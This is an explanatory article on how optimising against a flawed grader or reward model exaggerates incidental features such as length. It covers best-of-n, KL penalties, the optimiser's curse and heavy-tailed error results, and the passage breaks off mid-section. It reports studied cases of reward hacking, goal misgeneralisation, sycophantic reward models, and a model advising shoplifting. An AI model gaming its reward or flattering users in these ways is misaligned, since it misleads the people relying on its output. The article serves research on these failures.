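# How optimisation overfits to incidental features of a goal representation, and the problem of pointing a system at its intended target

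## What a goal representation is and what optimising against it means

A system that pursues a goal needs a way to judge its options, called a goal representation. This may be a formula, a set of examples that people have labelled good or bad, a neural network that scores options, or a concept in the system's world model (its internal account of what exists and how it behaves). The representation stands in for what somebody wanted, but it usually includes unintended details as well. Optimising against it means searching for options that score well, which can exaggerate those details until the results no longer match the intention.

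Suppose a firm has an AI system write research reports and uses a second program to grade them. The firm wants reports that are correct and help its analysts make decisions. The grader is a neural network trained on marks people gave to earlier reports. It gives higher marks to correct, well-argued reports. Although nobody at the firm asked for length, it also gives slightly higher marks to longer reports, even if the extra pages only repeat earlier ones.

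### Objective, representation and search

The *intended objective* is whatever the designers or users, in this case the firm, want to bring about, whether or not anyone can write it down. The grader is a *goal representation*, which is whatever an optimiser uses to judge options. The mark it gives a report is the *proxy score*. The search is the procedure that finds highly marked reports. For example, the firm might have the system write a hundred reports and keep the one with the best mark, or it might retrain the system to write highly marked reports.

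How much harm a faulty grader does depends heavily on how many options it is used to choose from. If the firm uses it to mark one report that a person has already decided to send out, an error of a point or so has little effect. If the firm uses it to pick one report from thousands, the length bonus helps determine which report people read. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) assigns each possible state of the world *s* a true value G(*s*) and a measured value M(*s*). A regulator who cannot consult G accepts the states for which M(*s*) is at least some threshold *c*. Raising *c* makes the selection stricter, but the rule still depends only on M.

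A grader's accuracy before any search begins is a poor guide to its accuracy once a search optimises against it. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) compared small language models as essay graders with a baseline that used only essay length, and the baseline did better than every model configuration. The baseline was a respectable predictor of human marks, but if it were used to choose essays, it would pick the longest one every time.

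### What counts as an incidental feature

An *incidental feature* is a property that raises the proxy score but is not part of the intended objective. In the firm's case, length is an incidental feature because padding alone raises the mark. A correlation between length and marks would not be enough to show this, since longer reports may score higher because they often cover more. Changing a report's length without changing its substance would test whether length itself affects the score.

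Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *RubricAtlas*. Ten AI agents wrote financial research reports in Chinese, and two language-model judges scored 989 of them out of 100 using detailed checklists. Longer reports scored higher. Under one judge, the trend implied about 3.1 extra points for a report 40% longer than another. Yet when Wang and colleagues added 40% of irrelevant text, or duplicated paragraphs, to 30 reports, neither judge's scores rose detectably. This tentatively suggests that long reports score well because of what they contain. But a test on 30 reports could rule out only gains above about 3 points, which is nearly the full gain the trend predicts. Wang and colleagues also did not test fluent, on-topic padding, the kind a writing system would be most likely to produce.

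The firm's grader in the example rewards length, an incidental feature, but some other graders don't. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six judges gave higher marks to longer answers to a given question, but writers whose answers averaged about 520 characters did no better overall than writers who used about 230 (0.868 against 0.875). *DEER* (2025) found little association between length and score across 800 reports. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found stronger evidence of a length bonus. When human annotators called two responses a tie and the language-model judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. This preference varied by judge, with GPT-4o-mini favouring long responses much more than people did and Qwen2.5-7B slightly less.

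*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical definition of nearly the same idea. It takes a list of measurable features of a response, such as its length, its politeness and how confident it sounds. A feature is "spurious" if, once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed, the expected true reward does not depend on it. This definition is precise, but whether a feature counts as spurious depends on the collection of responses and on what else is on the list. For example, if nobody has measured how complete the answers are, length will carry information about completeness, and the definition will class length as relevant. Lamparth and colleagues accept this limitation because preference data alone cannot fully separate what causes quality from what merely accompanies it.

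### Overoptimisation, Goodhart's law and overfitting

*Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the intended objective falls. At the firm, the report the grader marks highest out of ten might be better than one taken at random, since the grader tracks quality to some extent. The highest-marked report out of ten thousand would score higher still, but it might be bloated and less useful to the analysts than the one picked from ten. Manheim and Garrabrant use the word for metrics of any kind. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply it to learned scorers and say that too much optimisation against one eventually hinders the true objective.

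The general worry is older than machine learning. In a 1975 paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant). The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities.

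A blog post, *Goodhart's law* (2018), reproduces what appears to be Goodhart's own account of the events behind the law. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had been most steadily related to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The account describes the law as a throwaway line based on limited observation. It does not cover how quickly or how badly a measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant later sorted the failures into four kinds by mechanism.

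*Overfitting*, a separate term, means that a model's fit to its limited training sample improves while its fit to new data worsens. Suppose the firm trains its grader on 500 marked reports and keeps another 100 aside. At first the grader's errors shrink on both sets. Later they keep shrinking on the 500 but begin to grow on the 100, because the network has started to fit accidents of the sample, such as the few best reports happening to be about shipping.

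An optimiser can "overfit" to a goal representation in that a heavily optimised report fits the quirks of its grader, much as an overfitted grader fits the quirks of its sample. But the usual check for overfitting, a trial on fresh data, can miss this problem. The firm's grader may predict human marks on fresh reports very well and still give higher marks for padding, provided that few of those reports contain any. The problem appears when the search produces reports unlike those the grader learned from. For this reason, Manheim and Garrabrant compare one type of Goodhart failure to prediction outside the sample. They add that in machine learning it often comes from *under*fitting, where a formula too simple for the true relationship does well on ordinary cases and badly on extreme ones.

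### How to measure optimisation pressure

*Optimisation pressure* means how strongly a procedure selects for a high proxy score. The simplest procedure is *best-of-n*: draw *n* candidates from the system, score them all and keep the highest scorer. The number *n* is then a natural measure of pressure, but it has no meaning for other methods, so researchers often convert it into a *KL divergence*, which expresses how far the optimised distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. To calculate it, take an output of the optimised system, divide its probability under the optimised system by its probability under the original, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over everything the optimised system produces:

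KL(new ‖ old) = average over new outputs *y* of ln [ new(*y*) / old(*y*) ]

It is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

and a short argument leads to it. Rank everything the system might write from 0, for the lowest score, to 1, for the highest. A single draw lands anywhere on this scale with equal probability. The best of *n* draws lands below a point *t* only if all *n* of them do, which has probability *t*ⁿ, so the density of the winner at rank *u* is *n u*ⁿ⁻¹. The original density was 1, so the KL divergence is the average of ln(*n u*ⁿ⁻¹) over winners. That equals ln *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of ln *u*, and the average of ln *u* over winners is −1/*n*.

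For *n* = 10 the result is 1.4 nats. For *n* = 100 it is about 3.6, which means the winning report is typically about 37 times as probable under the selection procedure as it was before. The result grows slowly from there, and Gao and colleagues reached only about 6 nats with 1,000 candidates and about 10 with 60,000.

The derivation doesn't depend on what the grader rewards, so choosing the best of 100 by accuracy and choosing the best of 100 by page count both give a KL of 3.6 nats. KL measures distance but not direction, which has to be found some other way.

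Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is an upper bound and can be a very loose one. In their counterexample, a system outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the scorer gives 1 the higher score. After a handful of draws a 1 has almost certainly turned up and more draws change little, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with *n*. The formula is accurate when the system is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the *n* draws, which is a safe assumption for reports of several pages but not for one-word answers. Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner outscores a fresh draw at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, or 99% for *n* = 100.

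### Reinforcement learning against a reward model

Reinforcement learning changes the writing system itself, whereas best-of-n only selects from its outputs. It uses a *reward model*, a network that engineers train on human or machine judgements to score outputs and then use as a training target. The firm's grader becomes a reward model once the firm uses its marks to train the writing system. The system writes a report, the grader marks it, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the system's internal weights, making the word choices in reports with above-average marks more probable and those in reports with below-average marks less probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. If padded reports get slightly better marks, padding becomes slightly more common each round, even though no instruction mentions length.

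Engineers often limit optimisation by penalising drift from the original system. The system then maximises its average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence from the original system, so a larger β penalises drift more. Beirami and colleagues state the exact solution, in which the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β). Actual training only approximates this. In the exact solution, one extra point of score, whether from a sounder argument or from four more pages, multiplies a report's odds against an otherwise equal rival by 2.7 when β = 1 and by 148 when β = 0.2.

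According to *Penalizing Length* (2025), Singhal and colleagues found in 2024 that a reward based on length alone could reproduce much of the improvement that developers had obtained from reinforcement learning with human feedback.

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods, such as best-of-n and reinforcement learning, though it gives regular trends within one method. Best-of-n always selects something the original system wrote, and the divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of *n*. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last, and they found that without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and also for the same amount of overoptimisation. Some changes to a system increase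 the divergence without affecting the proxy score or the true one, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little divergence. The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score.

### Two questions

One question about the firm's grader is whether the length bonus remains a nuisance or comes to dominate as the firm selects harder, and what determines which happens. This question is about a flawed representation that already exists.

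The other question is how a representation could refer to the right thing to begin with. The grader's only input is text. The firm cares whether the companies are as the reports describe them and whether its analysts make better decisions, and neither of those is a property of the text. The *pointing problem*, which some writers call the pointers problem, is how to specify what in the world a goal refers to.

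## How incidental features get into a goal representation

The length bonus in the firm's grader could have several origins. Every good report in the training set may also have been long, so the marks did not separate length from quality. The people who marked the reports may have preferred long ones. Or the network may have picked up a pattern that no person intended or would notice. These cases need different fixes, and adding more data of the same kind often does not help.

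### Training data that fit more than one goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

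The reward was correct throughout, but on the training levels an agent that goes right earns as much as one that seeks coins, so the reward could not favour either. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed it somewhat less often than that, even when training included no randomly placed coins, so it had apparently learned a little about coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found no sign of this, as their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent find it anywhere.

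The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic is the nearest thing to a goal representation, because training uses its estimates to judge the actor's moves. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. When Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one the agent could walk through, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going through it in all 114 trials. The actor had learned to go right rather than to seek the wall that the critic had learned to value, although both learned from the same data.

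Shah and colleagues say that a learning system shows *goal misgeneralisation* when, in a new setting, it is still capable of achieving the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits a different one. "Capable" means that a little tuning, such as a new prompt or a few more examples, would make the system do the task well. An agent that fell into every pit would not qualify, because it would lack that capability. The definition also assumes that the feedback during training was correct but did not settle what the system should do in new settings.

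Their simplest example needs no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights by watching a customer, Alice, and assumes that she scores each flight by adding a weight *c* times its cost, a weight *s* times its number of stops, and a weight *n* if it flies at night. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In each of two training choices, she picks a direct night flight over two flights that have one stop. After the common terms cancel, her choices imply only that

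*s* ≤ 3*c*,  *s* ≤ *n* − *c*  and  *s* ≤ *n* + *c*.

A strong enough dislike of stops satisfies all three conditions, whatever the signs of *c* and *n*. For example, the weights 1, −5 and 2 satisfy them, but describe someone who enjoys high prices and night flights. An assistant with those weights would predict both of Alice's past choices, but given a list of direct flights at similar prices, it would book her on a night flight. Seeing Alice make the same two choices a thousand times would not rule these weights out.

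### What decides between goals that fit equally well

When several goals fit the training data equally well, Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn whichever is easier, either because it depends on simpler features or because it brings reward more often. In one of their maze games, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned.

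A short calculation shows how a slight initial leaning can grow. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a system as a mixture of fixed policies, or ways of behaving. Policy *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, proportional to e raised to the power ηᵢ, and training adjusts the η values to raise the average reward. Each ηᵢ then changes at the rate *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*), where *r*ᵢ is the policy's own average reward and *R* is the average for the whole mixture. For two policies that share the highest reward *r*, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights changes at the rate

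(*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*r* − *R*).

This is positive if policy 1 starts out more likely and the mixture still contains a policy that earns less reward. If "go right" begins even slightly more likely than "get the coin", training widens the gap, although the two earn the same reward on every level. The calculation treats the policies themselves as fixed, whereas real training also changes them.

An incidental goal can also begin as a useful step towards the intended one. Langosco and colleagues built a game in which the agent earns reward by opening chests and needs a key for each. After training in levels with twice as many chests as keys, the agent kept collecting keys in levels with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. Agents in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also collected too many keys in a version of this game.

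### The same failure in language models

Shah and colleagues found a case that involved no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask the user for. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before it answered.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment closer to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train small open models on questions whose correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, not far above guessing, and the share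 of questions it answered with A rose from 26% to 94%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems under the same training, but size alone did not predict which models would fail.

Some of the affected models still worked out the right number but then chose A. A language-model judge found this in 66% of problems for Qwen2.5-3B, while a simpler check of the last number in the reasoning found it in 19%. Although these estimates differ widely, both suggest that the model had kept some of its mathematical ability but lost the link between its result and its choice. The habit also spread to other school and college subjects. On a 50-question test of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for versions trained on shuffled answers. After 200 further training steps with shuffled answers, models from two of its three training runs still chose A about 84% of the time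 on that test, so preventing a false correlation may be easier than training it away.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built a starker case. They first trained a small model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on the same questions when labelled B from 40% to zero. This shows that reward can select a whole pattern of behaviour, including parts the training never exercises. We can infer little from this about how often ordinary training produces such patterns, and the researchers do not expect their models to resemble natural failures closely.

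Some cases arise without anyone designing them. Shah and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They also discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model may have seen few harmful requests in training and learned to be informative even when the answer was harmful. But the people comparing its answers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. If they did, the error was in the labels, and the model learned from them correctly.

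### Preferences that evaluators bring with them

Unlike an ambiguous training set, a systematic preference in the scorer makes the score itself wrong. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models, mostly on questions with known answers. Four of the models ranked near the top of their field.

The test for agreement with the user kept only the questions that a reward model got right unaided, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models chose the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The test for confident tone put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. When the correct answer carried this hedge, accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect one dropped by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, all five models favoured the one without the hedge.

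The five reward models responded less uniformly to length. Fein and colleagues compared correct solutions averaging 171 words with padded versions averaging 477. The oldest model favoured the padded versions, and across a broader set of responses its scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with length. Several newer models were more likely to rank a wrong answer above a correct one if the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

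The effect of agreement is harder to remove than the effect of length, because users who suggest an answer are often right, so agreeing with them is evidence of correctness. Fein and colleagues removed much of the length effect by deleting one direction from the network's internal activity, but doing the same for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared replies that endorse a user's misconception with replies that correct it, and found that public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score for a significant share of prompts.

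Audits like these have to separate features that often occur together. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used a language model to make answers vaguer and then concrete again at about the same length, so that length would not explain differences in score. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) had no such control, and its language-model judges gave higher sycophancy scores to longer responses, with a rank correlation of 0.18 over 1,200 responses and up to 0.55 within one category. The judges may have been reacting to length, or the longer responses may have contained more flattery. In another category the correlation was −0.16. Lamparth and colleagues studied responses to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that those endorsing the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A scorer that penalises length could therefore encourage flattery in one setting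 and discourage it in another.

These audits show that the scorers are biased, but they are weaker evidence about where the biases came from, since human raters, the choice of training examples and the underlying language model could each contribute. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled a test set from human votes that went against the longer or more heavily formatted response. A reward model that fails on these cases has a stronger bias towards length or formatting than the people it is supposed to imitate.

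### Patterns that only the scorer responds to

Some features predict labels well but mean nothing to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed this for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered pictures very slightly, so that a dog still looked like a dog to people but a trained classifier labelled it a cat. They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures, using the first classifier's wrong labels. To a person, the new training set was mislabelled. Yet the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the alterations must have contained patterns that are correlated with cats in ordinary pictures. The paper calls such patterns *non-robust features*, which are useful for prediction but can be reversed by a tiny change to the input.

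Reward models for text also respond to properties that no rater asked for. Fein and colleagues roughly gauged whether a response had a particular language model's style by measuring how much more probable it was under that model than under a panel of others. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model, or 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings. They also found that an answer's position in a list affected its score in all five reward models.

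Language models used as judges may also respond to incidental features. One benchmark that *BiasReducer* draws on tests them for seven superficial influences, including appeals to authority, attractive presentation, emotional tone and concreteness. People are also swayed by some of these, so it is not always clear whether a preference reflects an evaluator's taste or an artefact of the scorer. A reward model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn the judge's biases and develop others during training.

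### The proxy compression hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, tries to explain all this with the *proxy compression hypothesis*, or PCH. The true value of a response depends on many features people care about, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, written together as *z*. The evaluator computes a simpler function, C(*z*), that discards much of the detail, so very different responses can receive the same score. For example, an evaluator that checks only the final answer gives equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated one.

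According to PCH, *reward hacking*, in which a system earns high reward without doing what its designers wanted, results from three processes. Compression creates the blind spots. Optimisation pushes the system into them, because a high score is easier to get there than by doing the task well. When developers retrain the evaluator and the system against each other, the two can settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them. Wang, Tian and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for easily measured traits, such as length and deference, that remain after compression has removed subtler ones.

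PCH is a hypothesis supported mainly by how many published failures it can organise. This is weaker evidence than a test that varies the amount of compression and predicts which failures follow. In PCH's notation, the true value of a response is also a single number, so reducing many features to one score cannot itself be the fault. The fault is losing distinctions that affect the true value. That still doesn't explain scores that add irrelevant distinctions, such as when a length bonus gives different scores to two reports of equal worth.

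CoinRun also fits PCH poorly. The survey lists goal misgeneralisation among the concepts closely related to reward hacking, but the CoinRun reward captured exactly what the designers wanted. As Langosco and colleagues point out, a system that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on it, whereas their agent scored badly. PCH is most useful for describing learned scorers and narrow automatic checks, which don't measure some of the things people care about.

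### Noise, bias and correlation

Whether more data would help depends on which kind of error the firm's grader has. Suppose each mark is the report's true quality, plus a bonus that all raters give for length, plus a random error of about 10 points:

mark = quality + shared bias + random error.

*Noise* is the random part of the error. If the raters' errors are independent, averaging the marks of *N* raters divides the typical error by √*N*, so 100 raters bring it down to about 1 point and 10,000 to about 0.1. Averaging does not reduce *bias*, the part of the error that all the raters share. If every rater adds 3 points to a padded report, the average is 3 points too high however many raters there are. Fresh marks from the same raters contain the same 3 points, so a held-out test will not expose the bias. Removing it requires different raters, different instructions or an independent check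 on quality.

*Correlation* causes trouble even if every mark is right. Suppose the grader computes *a* times the strength of a report's evidence plus *b* times its length, and the two are always equal in the training set. The marks then determine only the sum *a* + *b*, so a grader that relies entirely on evidence fits them as well as one that relies entirely on length. More reports of the same kind do not help, because each gives the same equation. Lamparth and colleagues note that a larger sample does not remove the similar ambiguity in preference data either.

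An imperfect correlation is less serious in principle than a perfect one. In a standard linear model with two features whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. At ρ = 0.99 that factor is about 50, so the firm would need roughly 50 times as many reports for the same precision, and at ρ = 1 no number would be enough. A few reports chosen to break the pattern, such as short ones with excellent evidence, help far more than a large batch of typical ones, much as placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels produced most of the improvement in CoinRun.

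Real networks can do worse than this calculation suggests. In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed in a region around the top right corner. The corner was an imperfect guide to the cheese, but the agents still used location as a substitute unless the region was quite large. Extra examples also cannot break a correlation that the raters cannot detect. If raters can't tell a well-written falsehood from a well-written truth, they will give both high marks however many reports they read.

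## How selecting for a high score selects for error

A firm that keeps the report with the highest mark tends to keep one that the grader has overmarked. The grader's errors would do little harm if they fell on the winning report no more often than on any other. Overmarking the winner makes its mark misleading and may also leave the firm with a worse report, depending on how large the errors can get and which reports have them.

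### Why the winner's score is too high

Write the proxy score of an option as

U = V + E,

where V is its true value and E is the grader's error. Suppose the grader is unbiased, so that if it marked the same report many times, the errors would average zero. The mark of a report chosen in advance is then right on average, but the mark of the winner is not.

To prove this, let *j* be the report with the highest true value in the pool. The winner's mark is always at least as high as *j*'s mark, and *j*'s mark averages V*ⱼ*, so the winner's mark averages at least V*ⱼ*. No report has a higher true value than *j*, so the winner's true value averages at most V*ⱼ*. The winner's mark is therefore too high on average, unless *j* wins every time.

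James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse*. It extends the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value even if every bidder's estimate is unbiased.

The curse is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work, describes a choice among ten actions whose values are estimated without bias. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. About nine times in ten, the highest estimate belongs to a bad action, because at least one of the five noisier estimates is usually much too high. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 for choosing at random.

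Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to pull noisy estimates harder. The ten actions have an average value of −$5 and a variance of 225. An estimate of $100 with an error variance of 10,000 then becomes

−5 + 225/(225 + 10,000) × 105 ≈ −$2.70,

while an estimate of $12 with an error variance of 4 becomes about $11.70, so a good action wins. The remedy requires the prior expectations and the variances to be right. Arbital warns that a search over a very large number of options would find the places where they are wrong.

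### Normal errors

Suppose that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the variance of U then comes from V, so a report's expected true value is half its mark:

expected V given U = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = U/2.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. Since U has a standard deviation of √2, the highest-marked of 100 reports has an average mark of about 3.55 and an average true value of about 1.77. For the highest-marked of 10,000, the figures are about 5.45 and 2.72.

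As the pool grows, the mark overstates the winner's quality by more, but the winner also gets better. A perfect grader would have found reports worth 2.51 and 3.85 on average, so the firm gets about 71% of the possible gain in both cases. The firm should discount the winning mark by half, but it has no reason to search less, because overoptimisation never happens in this example.

### Errors with heavier tails

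The normal case depends on how quickly large errors become rare. With normal errors, a report with a mark of 10 is about 72 billion times as likely to have a true value of 5 and an error of 5 as a true value of 0 and an error of 10, because two moderate surprises are far more likely than one extreme surprise.

Now suppose that large errors follow a power law, with a density proportional to 1/E³. An error of 5 is then only 8 times as likely as an error of 10, while a true value of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than a true value of 0. A report with a mark of 10 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary report with an error close to 10.

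A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa argued that when the error is independent of the true value, the weight of its tail decides whether strong optimisation pays. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a precise version for an optimiser that accepts every option scoring at least *t*. As *t* rises, the expected true value of the accepted options returns to the average for all options, provided that:

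- V and E are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- E is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high threshold about twice as often as a single error does, which means that one extreme error usually accounts for a very large sum.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than E. For some *p* greater than 1, *t*ᵖ × P(V > *t*)/P(E > *t*) falls to zero as *t* grows.

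They also proved an opposite result for very light tails. If P(E > *t* + 1)/P(E > *t*) falls to zero, as it does for normal errors, and V is independent of E and has no upper limit, then the expected true value of the accepted options grows without limit.

Some distributions give an outcome between these two results. Suppose V is standard normal and the chance of an error above *t* is e^(−*t*). As selection gets stronger, the expected true value of the top scorers approaches 1, which is one standard deviation above average, so further selection eventually neither raises nor lowers it much.

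"Catastrophic" has a limited meaning here. A discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* compares the effect to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses a skill and performs about as well as chance at it, but not much worse. Similarly, in the heavy-tailed result, selection loses its benefit but does not push true value below average. Independent error cannot do that when options are chosen by score, because a higher true value always makes a high score more likely. Selection can do worse than a random pick only if the error depends on the true value, as in Arbital's example, where the bad actions have noisier estimates.

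Kwa and colleagues checked whether reward models' scores have heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from the language model Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, and so did a smaller reward model's scores for random text. Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences were harder to interpret. An automated search for unusual high-scoring text found only sequences that had modest scores and that Llama would almost never write.

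This suggests that the errors have light tails too, but does not prove it. A sample of 16,000 responses would probably miss an error that affects one response in a million. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice.

### How training amplifies a single feature

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reweights outputs in proportion to e^(*r*/λ), where *r* is an output's reward and λ is the penalty weight (written β earlier). A smaller λ therefore means stronger optimisation.

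Suppose padding adds 0.2 to a report's reward. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of a padded report, relative to an otherwise equal unpadded one, by e^(0.2/λ), which is 1.2 when λ = 1, 7.4 when λ = 0.1 and about 22,000 when λ = 0.02. If 1% of reports were padded initially, and padding were unrelated to everything else in the reward, the padded share would rise to about 1.2%, 7% and 99.6% respectively.

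At λ = 0.02, a sounder argument that raises the score by 0.3 points would multiply a report's odds by more than 3 million. Strong optimisation can therefore make padding almost universal without making the arguments worse. Whether quality falls depends on which reports contain the padding.

The economist Joshua Gans makes this dependence explicit. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the reward of an output as

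*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*,

where *q* is the probability that the output is acceptable, *s* is a spurious feature and α measures how well the reward is aligned with acceptability. By his Proposition 6, training multiplies the weight of each quality level *q* by

e^(α*q*/λ) × *m*(*q*),

and then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The factor *m*(*q*) is the average of e^((1−α)*s*/λ) over the original system's outputs of quality *q*.

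Gans calls this "Goodhart amplification", but the formula does not by itself imply that quality falls. If *s* is independent of *q*, then *m*(*q*) is the same at every quality level and cancels out. The distribution of quality is then the same as if the firm had trained on quality alone with a larger penalty weight, λ/α. This requires *m*(*q*) to be finite, which it is for a bounded feature but not for a heavy-tailed one. Quality can fall when *m*(*q*) is largest for poor outputs.

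An appendix to the paper gives an example with three possible outputs and α = 0.6:

| Output | Initial probability | Quality *q* | Spurious feature *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare exploit | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, average quality is 0.743, and reward and quality are positively correlated. As λ approaches zero, the system produces only the exploit and average quality falls to 0.4. Gans gives these two endpoints, and the values between them follow from the same formula. As λ decreases, quality rises to 0.82 at λ = 0.1, peaks at about 0.86 near λ = 0.035, then falls to 0.78 at λ = 0.01 and 0.55 at λ = 0.005.

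At first, training mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones, because the gap in reward between them is 0.14. The exploit beats the good output by only 0.02, so this difference only matters much later, when the mediocre output has almost disappeared. The remaining choice is then between the good output and the exploit, which is worse but has a higher reward.

In general, as 1/λ increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and reward among the outputs the system *currently produces*. Quality improves while this covariance is positive and declines once it is negative. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same condition for a softened best-of-n, which chooses among candidates at random but favours those with higher scores. The covariance among the original system's outputs determines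 only the initial change in quality. In Gans's example this covariance is positive, so it would not have warned the firm of the exploit.

### When more selection helps and when it hurts

Some errors do no damage. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that if a grader adds the same number of points to every report, the marks are wrong but the ranking is still perfect, so the firm keeps the best report.

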